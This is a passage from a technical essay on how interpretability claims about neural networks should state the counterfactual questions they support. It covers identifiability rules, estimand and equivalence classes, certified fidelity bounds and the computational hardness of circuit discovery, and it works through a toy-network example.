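Another approach is to design the model so that its training data determine the answers to chosen counterfactual questions. *From Black-box to Causal-box* (Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim, 2025) studies models that first identify named features of an image and then predict from those features. In the paper's main example, a model judges whether a face is attractive using gender, smiling and high cheekbones. A counterfactual question about this model is whether it would still have judged a smiling man attractive had he not smiled.

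Suppose the model answers yes whenever the person smiles or has high cheekbones. Smiling raises the cheekbones, so to know whether the model would still have answered yes if this man hadn't smiled, we need to know whether his cheekbones would still have been high. Hwang and colleagues construct two causal models that give the same probabilities for everything we can observe, so we can't tell which is right from any number of ordinary photographs. Yet the probability that his cheekbones would still have been high is 0.3 in the first and 0.5 in the second. (The paper prints 0.2 for the first, which doesn't match its own equations.)

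They prove a general rule for when this problem arises. Let T be the features the model uses and W the features that the question changes. Data on ordinary cases settle the answer exactly when

T ⊆ W ∪ ND(W)

where ND(W) stands for the features that W does not influence. A model that uses only smiling and gender passes for questions about smiling, and adding cheekbones makes it fail. A model that works directly from the image always fails, because every feature influences the image.

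When a model passes, we can compute the answer in two steps:

P(Ŷ_{w′} | x) = Σ_t P(Ŷ | w′, t without W) P(t | x)

We estimate the features t from the image x, replace those in W with the new values w′, and apply the model's final step to the result.

For any list of questions, there is a single largest set of features that a model may use. To find it, we only need to know which features the changed ones influence, not the rest of the causal graph. Adding questions to the list can shrink this set but never enlarge it, so a longer list can reduce accuracy by leaving the model with less information for its predictions.

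Changing the question can avoid the trade-off. We could ask what the model would have answered if the man had not smiled but his cheekbones had stayed high. W then includes both features, and the model that uses all three features passes and still answers yes.

The rule about images doesn't conflict with the case for rerunning networks. We can run an image classifier on any edited photograph and read its output, but we don't know how the photograph would have looked had the man not smiled. The same distinction applies to the chemistry question. "Had the model not believed the user was a child" is about the model's state, while "had the user been an adult" is also about the user, who might have written a different prompt.

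Hwang and colleagues tested the rule on 60,000 images of coloured digits, some with a bar at the top. The digit influenced whether there was a bar, and the researchers knew the right counterfactual answers because they had generated the data. The model that used digit, colour and bar was the most accurate at ordinary prediction, but its estimates of what would happen if the digit changed were very inaccurate. The models that did not use the bar predicted less accurately but estimated the effect of changing the digit correctly. All the models gave correct estimates for questions about colour, which influences neither of the other features.

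Hwang and colleagues also trained models on photographs of celebrities. The model that used only smiling and gender consistently rated people as more attractive when the researchers changed "not smiling" to "smiling", while models that also used cheekbones often didn't. They point out that the result for the smiling and gender model agrees with common sense. Nobody can observe how the same photograph would have turned out with a smile, so this experiment can't confirm the estimates as the digit experiment did.

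## How should an interpretability claim state the questions it supports?

The claim "E2's circuit is faithful" is true if we replace the rest of the toy network with zeros, but false if we replace it with values from other inputs. A reader can't tell from the claim alone which test we used.

Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers state three things with every claim:

- the estimand, which is the exact quantity that would answer the question, as opposed to the procedure for estimating it
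- the intervention class, which is the set of changes to the network that the claim covers
- the equivalence class, which is the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well.

A paper might claim that h1 and h3 are the circuit for y. One possible estimand is the share of runs in which the output stays correct when everything outside the circuit takes its value from a random input. The intervention class is then replacement of h2 and h4 with values from a real input, and the share is 7/8. The circuit of h2 and h3 also scores 7/8, so it belongs to the same equivalence class, and the evidence supports calling h1 and h3 "a circuit" but not "the circuit".

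The equivalence class depends on which tests researchers can run. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. A quantity is identifiable if every explanation that fits the evidence gives the same value for it. If we have seen only ordinary runs of the toy network, its output on (1,1) with h1 set to 0 is not identifiable, because E2 gives 0 and E3 gives 1.

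Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, borrow a similar rule from econometrics. Authors should list the assumptions that lead from the experiment to the causal claim, test at least one, and say how the conclusion changes if an assumption fails. For activation patching, one such assumption is that the patch doesn't switch on a normally dormant pathway. None of the ten papers Lin and Liu examined had a section on such assumptions, and eight relied fully or partly on a score, such as faithfulness, instead. They picked the papers by hand, and a single person coded them. In a follow-up on 30 papers, two people also found no such sections, but they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so this is weak evidence about the main texts.

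In an earlier paper, *What's Your Use Case?* (2023), Reber, Garbacea and Veitch use Pearl's hierarchy to break the goal of mechanistic interpretability into separate claims, each with its own method of evaluation. They also want to turn these evaluations into training objectives, so that a method can learn the kind of explanation a user needs. Joshi and colleagues add the question of which rival explanations would have passed the same test.

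Pearl's levels don't distinguish queries about the output from local queries, so a claim also has to name the variable that the researchers measure to answer the query.

### How often wording outruns evidence

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, most of them from major machine learning and language conferences and their workshops. They chose the papers to cover the main methods, not at random. Each claim got one level on Pearl's hierarchy for its method and another for its wording. Activation patching counts as level 2, for example, while "the model encodes X" and "this is the circuit" count as level 3. The gap is

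max(0, level of the wording − level of the method)

Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, made the main set of annotations under human oversight.

| Gap | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 46.5% |
| One level | 76 | 41.1% |
| Two levels | 23 | 12.4% |

The table leaves out one claim that had no empirical method. Of the other 185, 99 (53.5%) allow a stronger reading than their evidence supports, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 63%. In a typical one-level gap, a paper describes a patching experiment as finding "the circuit". The rate was no higher in abstracts than in the rest of the papers. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, at 64%, and applied papers had the lowest, at 35%.

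Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then classified the same claims from identical instructions. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and they set a threshold of 0.6 in advance. Alpha was 0.66 for the level of the method but 0.56 for the level of the wording. All seven models chose the same level for the wording in 34% of cases. The share of claims judged to have a gap ranged from 34% (DeepSeek V3) to 66% (Mistral Large). Opus 4.5 found gaps in 42% this time, using a fixed prompt. Agreement between language models is also weak evidence that they are right, because they learned from much of the same text.

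The "roughly half" figure therefore depends a good deal on who is counting and what rules they follow. The instructions treat "may encode" as "encodes", and "the circuit" as a claim of uniqueness even where it may only mean "the circuit we found". If we count the 12 claims whose gap comes only from such rules as having no gap, the figure falls to 47.0%. Joshi and colleagues say the study measures how readers could misunderstand the claims, not whether the findings are wrong.

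Joshi and colleagues' instructions to annotators put "encodes" at level 3, but their checklist for authors puts "X encodes Y" at level 1. A study that trained a classifier on activations and concluded that "the model encodes X" would have a two-level gap between claim and evidence by the instructions and none by the checklist. The instructions also put interchange interventions at level 2, while the checklist puts them at level 3. It seems safer to write out the query than to rely on a verb. "A linear classifier can read from layer 8 whether the subject is plural" leaves much less room for dispute than "layer 8 encodes number".

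### Saying what a score averages over

For numerical scores, Asiaee gives the estimand a standard form, which he calls Certified Interventional Fidelity. Each test draws an input X from a declared distribution D and an intervention I from a declared distribution Π, and produces a result Y between 0 and 1. The score is an estimate of

θ = average of Y(X, I) over X from D and I from Π

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) fits this form if we set Y to 1 when the two models' outputs agree. Patching scores also fit it once we limit them to the range from 0 to 1.

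Suppose the researchers fix the number of tests n in advance. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate lies within ε of θ with probability at least 1 − δ if

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

To be within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, we set both ε and δ to 0.05. This gives 3.689 / 0.005 = 737.8, so 738 tests are enough. To be within 1 point, we would need 18,445 tests.

The formula no longer applies if the researchers check the results as they come in and stop when they like them, because every check is another chance to be misled. Asiaee's simplest remedy divides the 5% risk of error among all the possible stopping points. The nth test gets a share proportional to 1/n², so the first gets 3.04% and the second 0.76%. The resulting intervals are all valid together, however often anyone checks, but they are wider. After 738 tests the margin is about 11 points instead of 5, and getting it down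 to 5 takes about 4,200 tests.

A second method needs far fewer tests when the results vary little. For each candidate value m of the true average, imagine a gambler who bets on whether the next result will be above or below m. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 times the starting amount is at most 5%. We can therefore reject any m for which the gambler's money reaches that amount.

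Asiaee tried both methods on a network that recognises handwritten digits. The explanations were reduced versions of the network that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. In each test, every retained unit had a probability p of taking its value from a second image, and Asiaee checked whether the network and its reduced version still named the same digit.

| How the reduced version was made | Agreement at p = 0.1 | Agreement at p = 0.5 |
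|---|---|---|
| Keep the units whose activations vary most | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Merge units and correct for the loss | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Keep units at random | 0.954 | 0.521 |

At p = 0.1, about 26 of the 256 units change in each test, and all three versions can be certified as at least 90% faithful. For the best version, this took 64 tests with the betting method and 1,141 with the simpler method. At p = 0.5, about 128 units change and none of the versions comes near 90%. The same reduced network can correctly be called "99% faithful" or "69% faithful" depending on p, so neither figure means much without it. The last row shows that a random choice of units scores 95% at p = 0.1, so a high score in that test is weak evidence that the chosen units are the right ones.

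The other main experiment used the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The researcher ran a corrupted prompt, restored a circuit of 3 to 13 attention heads to their values on the clean prompt, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name this recovered. Average recovery was between 96% and 97% for every circuit. The betting method certified at least 90% recovery after 102 tests for the circuit of 13 heads and after 110 for the circuit of three.

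These are precise answers to a narrow question. Recovery above 100% counts as 100%, so the score can't detect the overshooting that Miller and colleagues found. The three heads are name movers, which act late in the computation, so their clean values already include the results of earlier heads. Restoring those values shows that the heads can pass on the right name, but not how the model computes it.

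Researchers often want to run extra tests on interventions that have caused failures, and they can do this without changing the claim if they weight the results. For example, suppose one kind of intervention makes up 10% of Π but half of the tests, and the explanation fails 40% of those tests and none of the others. The unweighted failure rate is 20%. Weighting each over-sampled test by 0.1/0.5, or one fifth, gives 4%, the correct rate for Π. In the digit experiment, this kind of sampling certified good explanations no faster and roughly doubled the number of tests for the best one, but it was more useful for finding failures.

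A confidence interval covers only the error from using a limited number of tests (Asiaee). The recoding that makes E5 fit the toy network would get a perfect score, and with enough tests we could make its interval as narrow as we wanted, so a claim must also state its alignment map.

### Can one number summarise the answers?

The philosopher James Woodward holds that an explanation answers what-if questions by showing how the outcome would have differed if something else had been different. Millière and Buckner's *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* applies his account of causes to language models. His account is close to Geiger and colleagues' definition of a parent.

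If explanations answer what-if questions, we can compare two of them by which questions they answer correctly. One is at least as good as another if it correctly answers every question that the other answers correctly. Some pairs of explanations can't be ranked this way. Let E6 be E2 with the correct claim h4 = a XOR b added.

| | Output on (1,1) with h1 set to 0 | Value of h4 on (1,1) |
|---|---|---|
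| E4 | Right | Wrong |
| E6 | Wrong | Right |
| E3, with h4 = a XOR b added | Right | Right |

The explanation in the last row is better than the other two for any purpose. Whether E4 or E6 is better depends on how much each question matters. If the first question has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, E4 scores w and E6 scores 1 − w. An engineer who plans to disable h1 should prefer E4, while someone who reads h4 as a signal that the two inputs differ should prefer E6.

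Any total score needs weights like these:

total = sum over queries q of w(q) × (1 if the explanation is right about q, otherwise 0)

Asiaee's D and Π are such weights. Making all pairs of inputs equally likely is also a choice, even if it looks neutral, and it suits people who care about all pairs equally. The formula also scores a wrong answer the same as no answer, so E3 and E4 tie, although E3 gives no answer about h4 and E4 gives a wrong one. Anyone who might act on the answer would want a wrong answer to score lower than no answer.

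Reporting two scores helps a little. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which requires an explanation to produce the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the explanation's intermediate values to match the network's on a given set of data. E4 passes the first and fails the second, so reporting both scores reveals its mistake about h4. E2 passes both because h1 and h3 have exactly the values it gives them on every ordinary run. Its mistake appears only under an intervention, which neither score includes.

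The purpose also determines how small the equivalence class has to be. Joshi and colleagues suggest that someone who steers a model may only need to know which group of directions carries a family of related concepts. Someone who edits a single fact needs to separate the individual elements within the group.

### Is it enough that a method works?

Many researchers would rather not specify which questions their claims support. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that the field should choose measurable tasks where success would bring it closer to its ultimate goals, and judge methods by their results on those tasks. This view is reasonable because researchers had spent years improving internal measures, such as how well a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations, that provide little evidence about what a model has learned.

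Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a chosen task matters only if it carries over to the real goal. They say it will if the results rule out other explanations of the model's internals that would also succeed on the task but fail later. Their example is classifiers trained on sparse autoencoder features, which did well on familiar data but failed when the data changed. They think the original data did not show which features would generalise.

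The reply is convincing for interventions on a model, but less so for prediction. Li and colleagues could use attention heads to predict which rule a model would follow, even though those heads apparently didn't produce the behaviour. A monitoring tool that works like this can be useful without a correct explanation of the mechanism. Varied new data test such a tool more directly than a list of causal assumptions does, though the list would still help in choosing which data to try.

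Researchers who judge a method by its usefulness also have to say what it is for. Hullman argues in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that an explanation can at best help people extract information that the model's inputs and outputs already contain. Before running a study, researchers should therefore work out how well an ideal decision-maker would do with that information and without it. If the difference is small, the task can't show whether an explanation helps. To calculate the difference, researchers have to state the decision and its stakes, and the stakes are again weights set by a purpose.

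### Questions that cost too much to settle

Some questions are well defined but take too much computation to answer. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how the computation needed to find circuits grows in networks made only of MLP layers. Checking whether a given circuit reproduces the network's output on one input takes a single run of each. Finding a circuit that does this with at most a given number of neurons is NP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size, unless P = NP, which nearly all experts doubt. If the circuit has to work on every possible input, the problem belongs to a class that is probably harder still, since we would have to rule out failures on all of them.

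Finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output is also NP-hard, as is finding a small set that overlaps with every circuit able to produce the behaviour. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't generally help, because under standard assumptions no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit that exceeds the smallest by at most a fixed number of neurons.

Explaining a network's output for all inputs can be easier than explaining it for one. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) studies small sets of input features that determine a network's output whatever the other features are. In neural networks, a smallest set that works for all inputs is easier to find than one for a single input. A single input can have exponentially many minimal sets, but only one minimal set works for all inputs.

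More modest questions are tractable. Adolfi and colleagues define a quasi-minimal circuit as one that reproduces the output and contains at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it. To find one, we can remove components in any order until the output changes. On the input (1,1) of the toy network, with zero ablation, we might remove h4 and then h3. Removing h3 changes the output, so we keep it as the known breaking point, and the circuit is h1, h2 and h3. Either h1 or h2 is superfluous, but we can't tell this from the search. The common practice of removing one component at a time is well suited to finding such circuits.

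Testing for backups is also feasible with only a few suspected components. Ten suspected components give 1,024 combinations to remove, and testing each combination takes one run per input.

These hardness results all concern the worst case. Trained networks could have structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. A claim about a large model should normally list "smallest", "only" and "on every input" among its untested queries.

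### A claim statement for E2

The toy network is small enough that we can state a claim about it completely. The claim is that the network computes y = h1 AND h3, where h1 = a and h3 = b, and that h2 is irrelevant.

- **Inputs:** all four, equally weighted.
- **Alignment map:** h1, h3 and y each stand for themselves, with no recoding.
- **Interventions:** setting h1, h2 or h3 to 0 or 1, and replacing h1 with its value on another input.
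- **Estimand:** the share of cases in which E2 gives the network's answer. We can work through every case, so there is no need for a confidence interval.
- **Explanations that fit equally well:** on ordinary runs, E3 and the version of E2 with h2 in place of h1. Setting h1 alone to 0 rules out E2 but not E3.

| Query | Result for E2 |
|---|---|
| **Supported** | |
| What is y on an ordinary input? | Right on 4 of 4 |
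| What are h1 and h3 on an ordinary input? | Right on 4 of 4 |
| What is y if we set h3 to 0 or 1, or h1 to 1? | Right on 4 of 4 each time |
| What is y if we set h1 and h2 to the same value? | Right on 4 of 4 for each value |
| **Refuted** | |
| What is y if we set only h1 to 0? | Wrong on (1,1) |
| What is y if we set only h2 to 1? | Wrong on (0,1) |
| What is y if only h1 takes its value from a random input? | Right 7/8 of the time |
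| Does y depend on h2? | E2 says no, but it does when h1 is 0 and h3 is 1 |
| **Untested** | |
| What is y if we set h1 or h3 to a value between 0 and 1? | E2 would first need a rule for such values |
| Does E2 describe other networks that compute a AND b? | Nobody has examined any |
| **No answer** | |
| What is h4, and what does it depend on? | E2 makes no claim about h4 |

An engineer who wants to stop the network from ever outputting 1 can see from this table that setting h3 to 0 will work, and that E2 can't be used to predict the effect of setting h1 to 0.
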